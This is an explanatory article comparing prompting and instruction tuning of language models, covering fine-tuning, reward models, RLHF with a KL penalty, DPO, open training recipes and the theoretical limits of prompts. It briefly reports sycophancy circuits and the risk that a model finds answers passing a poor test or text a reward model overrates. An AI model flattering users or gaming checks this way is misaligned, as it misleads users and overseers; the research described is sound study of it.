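# Steering language models: instruction tuning and prompting compared

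## What are the two ways of steering a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and the other chat assistants run on such models. People can change a model's output in two main ways. The first is to train the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. Developers usually do this through instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with good responses, and people's judgements of which of several responses is better. The second is prompting, which changes the text the model receives but not the model itself. Nearly every assistant now on sale depends on both, so it is hard to say how much of its behaviour comes from each.

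### How a model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To generate text, a computer samples a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special end marker. The same process generates essays, translations and computer code.

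The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or, loosely, weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama), and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each error, they adjust the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its weights encode a lot of grammar, facts and arithmetic, because these help it predict text. For example, it needs some arithmetic to reliably continue "The square root of 4 is".

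One more setting affects what comes out. The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Temperature is a number that divides all the scores before this step. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

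| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

At temperatures close to zero, the computer picks the most probable word almost every time, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. At high temperatures, the choice is close to random. The four words have the same order of probability in every row. Temperature controls how often the computer picks a less probable word, but making a different word the most probable requires changing the weights or the text.

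### Why a base model may answer a question with more questions

Pretraining makes a model good at continuing documents, but a question in a document isn't always followed by an answer. In exam papers, quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions, one question often follows another. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

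Newer base models do the same. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reproduces outputs from Ministral-3-8B, which Mistral released in base and tuned versions in December 2025. Asked to list three causes of World War I, the base version produced the user names, ID numbers and 2013 timestamps of a homework-help site. On other prompts it added more quiz questions or kept repeating variations on one question.

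A base model can have the relevant knowledge but lack the habit of giving an answer and then stopping. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued correctly with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for a gambling law and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

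### One request in three set-ups

The following example is invented, for illustration only. The request is: "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?"

If a base model receives only that line, a likely continuation is "How do I get coffee out of a cotton shirt? How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" The line looks like an entry in a household-tips index, so the model adds more entries. It might also produce a forum post with a poster's name attached, or a decent answer. Each of these continuations has some probability, and sampling picks one.

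A user can give the same base model two solved examples before the request. Each has a question marked Q, one about grass stains and one about ink, and a two-sentence answer marked A. The wine question comes next, followed by an A with nothing after it. By far the most natural way to continue this document is with two sentences about wine. A prompt that includes worked examples of the task is called a few-shot prompt. After answering, the model will probably write another Q, because the document so far is a series of them, so the user has to cut the output off.

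With a tuned model, the request alone is enough. The model produces advice to blot the stain with cold water, perhaps a warning that hot water can shrink wool, and then the end marker.

Lecture slides from Berkeley's CS 288 course (2026) illustrate the same point with translation. When the prompt is a request to translate "The hippopotamus ate my homework" into Chinese, a base model continues with the same request about a giraffe. It translates the sentence if the prompt first lists English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese translation. The rule on the slides is to format the prompt as if it were a web document. This is workable, but the user has to think of a document in which the desired answer would come next.

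### The difference in symbols

Write x for the user's request, y for the response and θ for the weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Prompting adds some text c, such as the two solved stain questions, and leaves the weights θ unchanged, giving p(y | c, x; θ). Instruction tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′ and adds no text, giving p(y | x; θ′). Using both gives p(y | c, x; θ′).

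The effect of c lasts only while c is in the text. The next conversation starts from the old probabilities unless somebody supplies c again, and other users of the same model are unaffected. A change from θ to θ′ is permanent and alters the probabilities for every x, including requests that the developers never thought about. Sometimes developers want this, because a model tuned on a range of instructions can follow new ones. But it can also have unwanted effects. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that tuning only on customers' tasks could lower a model's scores on some academic language tests, though mixing some of the original pretraining text into the tuning reduced the drop.

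### Kinds of prompt

Strictly speaking, the prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes, so it includes both c and x. The simplest addition is an instruction, such as "answer in one sentence". For a base model, the position of the instruction also matters. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, warn that if "Translate English to French:" is followed by a line from a hotel review, the model may continue the review in English. Putting the instruction after the review leaves fewer plausible continuations.

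A few-shot prompt includes examples, which show the task instead of describing it. A prompt with an instruction and no examples is called zero-shot. A prompt can also assign the model a role, such as a patient tutor or a copy editor, which sets the tone and vocabulary without spelling them out.

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator of a service writes and that applies to the whole conversation. The software places it silently before whatever the user types. It can combine instructions, examples and roles. A minimal one tells the model that it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and should answer concisely and correctly. Real ones are much longer. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to about 1,700 words, by Jurafsky and Martin's count. The network receives the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with the user's request at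 the end.

Such text can improve a model's output a good deal. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, meaning that the model adapts to examples or instructions in the prompt with no change to its weights. They tested GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as fitted. GPT-3 could not look anything up, and examples of other trivia questions presumably do not supply the missing facts, so "learning" may be too strong a word for the gain. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that better scores alone cannot settle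 that question.

### From few-shot prompts to tuned assistants

Jurafsky and Martin date prompting as a method to 2019. Before then, researchers who wanted a program to sort reviews or answer questions would train a model on labelled examples of that one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. In 2020, GPT-3 made prompting look like a serious alternative. With 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, it sometimes matched models trained on those larger datasets, and it set a record on TriviaQA for systems that don't look up documents. It did poorly on other tests, including ANLI, which measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

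The next step was to train a model to follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a base model with 137 billion parameters, rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, each in ten wordings, and trained the model on the mixture. They sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and left out of training every dataset of the type being tested, so that a good score could not come from practice on that kind of task. The resulting model, FLAN, was given only an instruction and beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10, and by a wide margin on ANLI.

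FLAN and GPT-3 started from different base models, so comparing them mixes the effect of tuning with differences in pretraining. Comparing FLAN with its own base model isolates the effect of tuning better. Wei and colleagues had to give the base model GPT-3's prompts because it could not follow plain instructions without tuning. Tuning raised its scores on most datasets, but helped on only three of seven tasks that took the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph. This is what one would expect if tuning mainly teaches a model to follow requests rather than continue documents, since that would help little when the task is already to continue a text.

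Sanh and colleagues built a similar model, T0, in the same year. Both drew mostly on academic datasets, which do not look much like what customers type. GPT-3's users still had to write careful prompts to get the text they wanted, and Fortune (2022) described this difficulty as an alignment problem in OpenAI's only commercial product. In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in that product, after tuning them on customers' own prompts and finding that human raters preferred their output to GPT-3's. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year.

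The order of work has stayed the same since. Developers pretrain a base model, then tune it in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example responses, and preference training then uses judgements of which response is better. Jurafsky and Martin use "instruction tuning" for the supervised step alone, while the wider sense covers both. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. After training, an operator writes a system prompt, and then a user types a message.

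### Three comparisons

"Is prompting as good as training?" can therefore mean at least three things.

- **A prompted base model against a tuned one**, or p(y | c, x; θ) against p(y | x; θ′). This was the live question between 2020 and 2022, and it asks whether a good enough prompt can stand in for instruction tuning.
- **A better prompt against more training, for a model already tuned.** A company that rents an assistant and dislikes its output faces this choice. Both options start from θ′, and the base model does not come into it.
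- **The two together.** Here the question is whether a prompt still adds anything after the extra training, and whether the training makes the model respond better or worse to prompts.

People often use evidence from one comparison of tuning and prompting to argue about another. InstructGPT's success over a prompted GPT-3 doesn't give a company that rents an assistant a reason to pay for more training. Similarly, a two-line prompt that gets excellent summaries from a current assistant doesn't show that prompts can replace tuning, because the assistant had already been tuned.

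Most prompts that people write today depend on instruction tuning. "You are a careful editor. Reply only with the corrected text" works because developers trained the model to treat such sentences as instructions. A base model continues them as it would the opening of a document, so it might produce the corrected text or more instructions to the editor.

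## How does instruction tuning change what a model produces?

Instruction tuning changes what a model produces only by changing the probabilities it assigns to possible responses. The tuned network has the same structure as the base model, with no separate component for following instructions. Each stage of training shifts the probabilities differently.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers begin by choosing a chat template, a fixed layout that turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. In the usual version, which Lambert describes, every message has one of three roles: system, user or assistant. The template puts a special marker and the name of the role before each message, and another marker after it. After the user's message, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes the response and ends it with the closing marker.

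A tuned model therefore still continues a document, much as a base model does when its prompt includes two solved questions about stains. But for a tuned model the document is always a transcript of a competent assistant, and the user doesn't have to set it up.

The training examples are transcripts of this kind with good responses already in place. With the same symbols as before, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is:

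loss(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + …]

Pretraining applies the same formula to every token of a document. In instruction tuning, the sum covers only the response, including its closing marker, so the model also learns when to stop. If the model gives the word "blot" a probability of 0.02 where it appears in the example, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.7. The request about red wine and a wool jumper adds nothing to the loss. Its words still influence the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to predict what users will ask. In longer conversations, some developers count every assistant turn in the loss and others count only the last.

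Developers also make smaller adjustments to the weights than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 30 times lower in supervised fine-tuning. A model can learn the new format quickly. An exercise in Lambert's book tunes a base model with 1 billion parameters on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers, but after a few hundred adjustments it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. Skills such as mathematics and programming take more data, and Lambert puts the useful amount for a general model at around a million prompts.

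Imitation is limited because each example contains one response, and training treats every token in it as correct. The examples don't show which of two acceptable answers people prefer, or which answers to avoid.

### The reward model

To create preference data, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Nobody can rate every response a model might write, so developers train a reward model on these choices to predict which other responses people would prefer.

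The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the results of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden strength s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]. If we write each strength as an exponential, s = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Statisticians call this function of the difference the sigmoid, σ. Rearranging it gives log[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B), so the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A to B. A lead of 1 means that judges prefer A about 73% of the time, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. A score has no meaning on its own, because adding 10 to every score would change none of these percentages.

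To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that scores every possible next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single number r for a request and its response. For each human choice the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is larger.

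The formula assumes that one number per response is enough to represent the judges' preferences. If half the judges like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model can only give short and long answers about the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

Next, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

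Left to itself, this process would look for whatever text gets the highest score, including text that no person ever judged and that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Take a single prompt, and write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y and p(y) for the new model's. Training tries to maximise:

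J = Σ p(y) × [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all possible responses. The penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model makes responses that the old one rarely gave more likely. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

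J = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets isn't a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Call its total Z, and let q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to 1. Then:

J = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards, so training can't affect it. The remaining sum is the divergence between p and q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible p is therefore q:

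new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

### A worked example

Suppose a model has just three possible responses to the request about the wool jumper: a vague one, a correct but rambling one, and a short correct one. The probabilities and rewards below are invented.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
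| Vague | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Rambling | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Short and correct | 3 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

For β = 1, multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward) gives 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00. Dividing each of these by their total, Z = 2.38, gives the fourth column. For β = 0.5, the multipliers are squared to 1, 7.4 and 403, and the short answer gets about 89% of the probability.

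At β = 1, the model doesn't give the best answer every time because of the penalty. Always giving the short answer would earn a reward of 3, but the penalty would be log(1/0.05), also about 3, so J would be close to zero. J is 0.40 if the model is left unchanged and 0.87 with the mixture in the table.

The formula can also be read in terms of odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3 means that people prefer the short answer to the vague one by 20 to 1. The starting model's odds were 14 to 1 in favour of the vague answer. At β = 1, training multiplies the model's old odds by the human odds, so the new odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the short answer.

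The formula only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities, however much more likely both become. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero because the formula multiplies the original probabilities.

Small values of β also narrow the output. At β = 1, the three responses are more evenly spread than at the start, because the reward went to the one the model rarely gave. At β = 0.5, a single response has 89% of the probability, and as β approaches zero, the highest-scoring response approaches 100%. This probably causes some of the loss of variety in tuned models.

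Real training only approximates the formula. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance would need a reward about 21β higher than that of a near-certain response to become equally likely. The model would also almost never write it during training, so its reward would have almost no chance to affect the weights. The formula treats each prompt separately, whereas changing a real network's weights affects its responses to all prompts. The limit also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the examples come from outside the model. If they contain something the model would hardly ever write, the loss on them is large and training makes large changes to reduce it.

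### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is expensive, since the model has to keep writing new responses and a second model has to score them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of both. It starts from the optimum above and solves for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the term with Z cancels. The loss for one human choice is then:

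loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Developers can compute this directly from a fixed list of chosen and rejected responses. The language model in effect serves as its own reward model.

The weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both responses often falls, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert suggests this may be one reason reinforcement learning, which keeps testing the model's own responses, can do better.

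### InstructGPT's recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for these stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the project's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. For the first version, the contractors had to invent prompts because GPT-3's users rarely wrote plain instructions.

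The contractors provided training data for the reward model by ranking four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking was a cheap way to collect many paired comparisons, since a ranking of four contains 6 and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for tuning the full-size GPT-3, because training a reward model as large as GPT-3 could be unstable. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices weren't used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. This is well above chance, but the rest of the tuning depends on a score that gets about three in ten comparisons wrong.

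Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts, without human responses or rankings. The penalty measured how far the model drifted from the supervised model. This stage made the model somewhat worse at reading comprehension and at translating French to English, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They applied the remedy mentioned earlier, mixing in pretraining text, by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting that text. The contractors liked the resulting responses about as much as before.

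The choice of prompts probably mattered as much as the algorithm. Contractors classified about 57% of customers' requests as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering, the tasks most common in academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. On customers' prompts, both did slightly worse than the version trained on 13,000 demonstrations.

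### How recipes have changed

The companies with the strongest models don't publish their full training methods, so the best evidence on current practice comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute released the data and code. The instruct version, which answers without a long written chain of reasoning, goes through supervised fine-tuning on 2,152,112 prompts, then DPO on 259,922, then reinforcement learning.

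People write much less of this material than they did for InstructGPT. Many of the prompts come from real users, but language models write most of the responses. The preferences are now partly automatic too. In one large group of DPO pairs, the chosen response comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Ettinger and colleagues assume that the larger model's response is better, without comparing the two. For other pairs, an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a person) compares the responses. They also had to adjust the pairs to favour brevity, because preference data of this kind tends to make models long-winded.

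The biggest change is in the reward. For many tasks, a program can check the response by comparing a maths answer with the known one, running code against tests, or counting paragraphs when the user asked for two. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the older method with a fixed rule of this sort in place of the learned reward model. The rule can't become biased towards flattery or length, though a model can still find answers that pass a poor test.

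Scores after each stage of the 32-billion-parameter instruct model (version 3.1) suggest what each stage does:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Exam-style knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
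| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Chat quality, by an LLM judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to follow checkable instructions, and the later stages barely changed its score on them. DPO produced the largest gain in chat quality. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain in competition maths but reversed some of the improvement in chat. Knowledge scores changed by only a few points throughout, as one would expect if tuning mainly reweights what the model had already learned.

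Reweighting could also explain the jump in maths, because a large gain in the score can come from solutions that the model already produced occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(5), or about 148, and the success rate rises to 89%. The scores alone don't show whether this happened in Olmo 3.

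A model learns little from reinforcement learning, however, if all its attempts fail. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus, a fully open family of 8- and 70-billion-parameter models from a group of Swiss institutions. The team had an early 8-billion-parameter version try each checkable prompt eight times without written reasoning. In one collection of 400,000 maths prompts, it answered only 11.9% correctly at least once. For each of the others, the supervised data included a worked solution that a stronger model had written and a program had checked.

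The team didn't add worked solutions everywhere, because with the model's reasoning mode on, they raised maths scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14. The drop was mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning got stuck in repetition. Apertus 1.5 used 3.7 million text examples for supervised fine-tuning and put reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Olmo 3's order. Developers evidently haven't settled on one sequence. Lambert describes another variant that spread in 2026, in which developers train separate specialist models for areas such as coding, then train a single model to match all of them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten specialists.

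A change in how base models are trained also affects any comparison with tuned models. Before tuning, Olmo 3's base model is trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, in which its developers deliberately included instructions with responses and written-out reasoning. They still call the result a base model, but its training data contains far more examples of an assistant responding to instructions than GPT-3's did.

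### Where tuning acts inside the network

A language model passes its internal numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version layer by layer, or copy internal numbers from one into the other and see how the output changes.

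Most of these studies find that tuning adjusts mechanisms that already formed during pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the attention heads that make Llama 3.1 8B go along with a user's stated opinion already exist in the base model. Tuning amplifies them and leaves the heads that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines the heads that settle conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 28, 36 and 34 layers. These heads sit mostly in the upper half of the network before and after tuning, and their median position moves by at most two layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) briefly surveys several similar results, including one in which DPO left an unwanted ability in place but bypassed it.

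Researchers agree less on which layers matter. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations from a tuned model into its base version and found the effect on preferred responses concentrated around layer 8 of 16. But the experiment covered only one pair of 1-billion-parameter models and 80 pairs of responses, so it is weak evidence for a general pattern. *Weight Patching* (2026) measures how much the weights changed in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and finds larger changes in the MLP blocks than in the attention heads across the layers.

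In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the late layers alone account for the effect of instruction tuning. Zhou took five pairs of base and tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and joined the early layers of one model in each pair to the late layers of the other. Zhou then measured how strongly each hybrid favoured the tuned model's next token over the base model's at the first point where the two models disagreed. The tuned late layers raised this margin by 0.76 logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax) when they followed the base model's early layers, and by 2.44 when they followed the tuned model's. Much of the late layers' effect therefore depends on changes in earlier layers, which counts against the idea that tuning is a superficial change to the last few layers.

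The pattern also depends on the training. Of seven models tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, one specialised in mathematics did just as well on maths problems when its early layers were replaced with the base model's. Several general instruction-following models, however, needed their own early layers.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether tuning changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. Laubrock studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. When given true and false statements containing a negation, the probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly. Tuning repaired the answers. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the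 probes again did well, but tuning made the answers worse on average.

Both results fit the view that tuning mainly changes how a model uses what it already represents, and they show that this change can improve or worsen its performance. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data. The model got better at spotting AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones.

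## How does a prompt act on a fixed model, and what can it not do in principle?

A prompt does not change a model's weights, yet two solved questions about stains are enough to get a base model to give advice about wine. One explanation is that the prompt serves as evidence about what kind of text the model has to continue. This explanation also implies limits on what a prompt can do.

### A prompt as evidence

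Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe pretraining as a loop. A random draw picks a task, the task generates a sequence, and training adjusts the network to predict that sequence better. A task here is any process that produces sequences with certain probabilities. The network sees the sequence but never learns which task produced it, so the best prediction available to it is an average over all the tasks:

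p(next | text so far) = Σ p(task | text so far) × p(next | text so far, task)

By Bayes' rule, p(task | text so far) is proportional to how common the task was in pretraining times the probability that the task would produce that text. Any other way of predicting has a higher loss on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian probabilities and its own. Reducing the loss therefore pushes a network towards Bayes' rule, although nobody programs the rule into it.

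On this account, a prompt only changes how much weight each task gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining contained nine pages of bare household questions for every page of questions with answers. If the prompt is a lone question about red wine, the odds are 9 to 1 that it comes from a page of bare questions. Suppose also that two answered questions are 1,000 times more likely to appear on a page with answers. Adding them to the prompt changes the odds to 1,000 to 9 in favour of a page with answers, a probability of about 99%.

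### Prompting a network trained on coin flips

Nobody can compute the formula for a real language model, because that would require listing all the tasks behind the text of the web. Genewein and colleagues used coin flips instead, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips. One was a transformer, the type of network today's language models use, and the other was an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each sequence came from a coin with its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A prompt for these networks is a series of flips placed before the ones they have to predict.

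A coin that lands heads with probability b produces a given series of h heads and t tails with probability bʰ(1 − b)ᵗ. All values of b were equally common in training, so this is also the weight each coin gets after the prompt. The average of b under these weights is Laplace's rule:

predicted probability of heads = (heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

The table applies the rule to several prompts, then to the same prompts followed by ten more flips, eight of them heads. The last two rows give the ideal predictions for someone who knows what coins are being used.

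| Prompt | Prediction after the prompt | After 10 more flips with 8 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 flips, no heads | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 flips, 2 heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 flips, 10 heads | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 50 flips, 25 heads | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| *Ideal for a coin with probability 0.2* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *Ideal for an even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins* | 0.50 | 0.80 |

To imitate a 0.2 coin, a prompt has to produce the right prediction and make it hard to shift. Three tails in a row give exactly 0.20, but an unusual run of heads then moves the prediction to 0.60. After a prompt of fifty flips, the same run moves it much less. With enough flips, the imitation becomes arbitrarily close, because nearly all the weight ends up on coins near 0.2.

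Genewein and colleagues tested prompts only six coin flips long. None of the 64 possible sequences made the networks predict a coin with bias 0.2 as well as possible, but a soft prompt of the same length did. A soft prompt is a prefix of trained number vectors that need not correspond to any token (here, heads or tails). Most of the methods that trained the weights also did very well.

### Mixed targets and new tasks

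When the target is an even mixture, each sequence is equally likely to come from a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and moves to nearly 0.2 or 0.8 within a few flips. A balanced prompt of 25 heads and 25 tails also gives 0.5, but it does so by putting the weight on fair coins. If eight of the next ten flips are heads, the prediction is still only 0.55, and the network would have done better with no prompt.

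No other series of flips solves the problem. The mixture needs two peaks, but the weights bʰ(1 − b)ᵗ always have a single peak, at the share of heads in the prompt, and it gets narrower as the prompt gets longer. In the experiments, no prefix of six items, text or soft, reached the ideal on the mixture, and neither did soft prompts of 25 vectors. Training all the weights reached it for both networks. So did LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains small additions to the weights, though it was tested only on the transformer. The tuned networks kept predicting well on sequences of 200 flips, although the tuning sequences had only 50. However, weight training spoils the network for its original task of predicting any coin, unless someone keeps a copy of the old weights.

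Genewein and colleagues draw two general limits from the theory. A prompt may be unable to produce a mixture of tasks, even when every task in the mixture was part of pretraining. It also can't produce a task that differs substantially from everything in pretraining. For a model that predicts coin flips by Laplace's rule, a strict alternation of heads and tails would be such a task, because the rule uses only the number of heads and tails and no prompt can make its predictions depend on their order. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training would not be different enough to count.

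The limit on mixtures depends on what the model was trained on. If the only coins in training had probabilities of heads of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely. A surprising prompt can also make a model less certain. If 999 coins in 1,000 are fair and one always lands tails, ten tails in a row make the two kinds of coin about equally likely. A user can also tell a large language model that the coin is one of two, since pretraining text presumably contains many such statements followed by text that agrees with them.

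It is also hard to say what counts as new for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Real models only approximate the ideal predictor, and they may behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. The coin experiments are good evidence that the limits exist, but they don't show which requests to a current assistant exceed them.

### What a prefix does in one attention layer

A separate argument about limits starts from the way a transformer combines information. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed a single attention layer. At each position, an attention head computes a score s for every token it can see. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors v, one computed from each token:

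aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ)

output = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Now put one extra token in front, with score s₀ and weight a₀. It adds exp(s₀) to the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top unchanged for every other token. All the other weights therefore shrink by the same factor:

new aⱼ = (1 − a₀) × aⱼ

new output = a₀ v₀ + (1 − a₀) × old output

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an added prefix takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The head's output moves halfway towards v₀, a vector that comes from the prefix and doesn't depend on the user's text. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, but each is still a combination of vectors that come from the prefix alone. Training the model's weights can change how the head computes attention scores, so it could reverse the ratio to 1 : 3 : 6.

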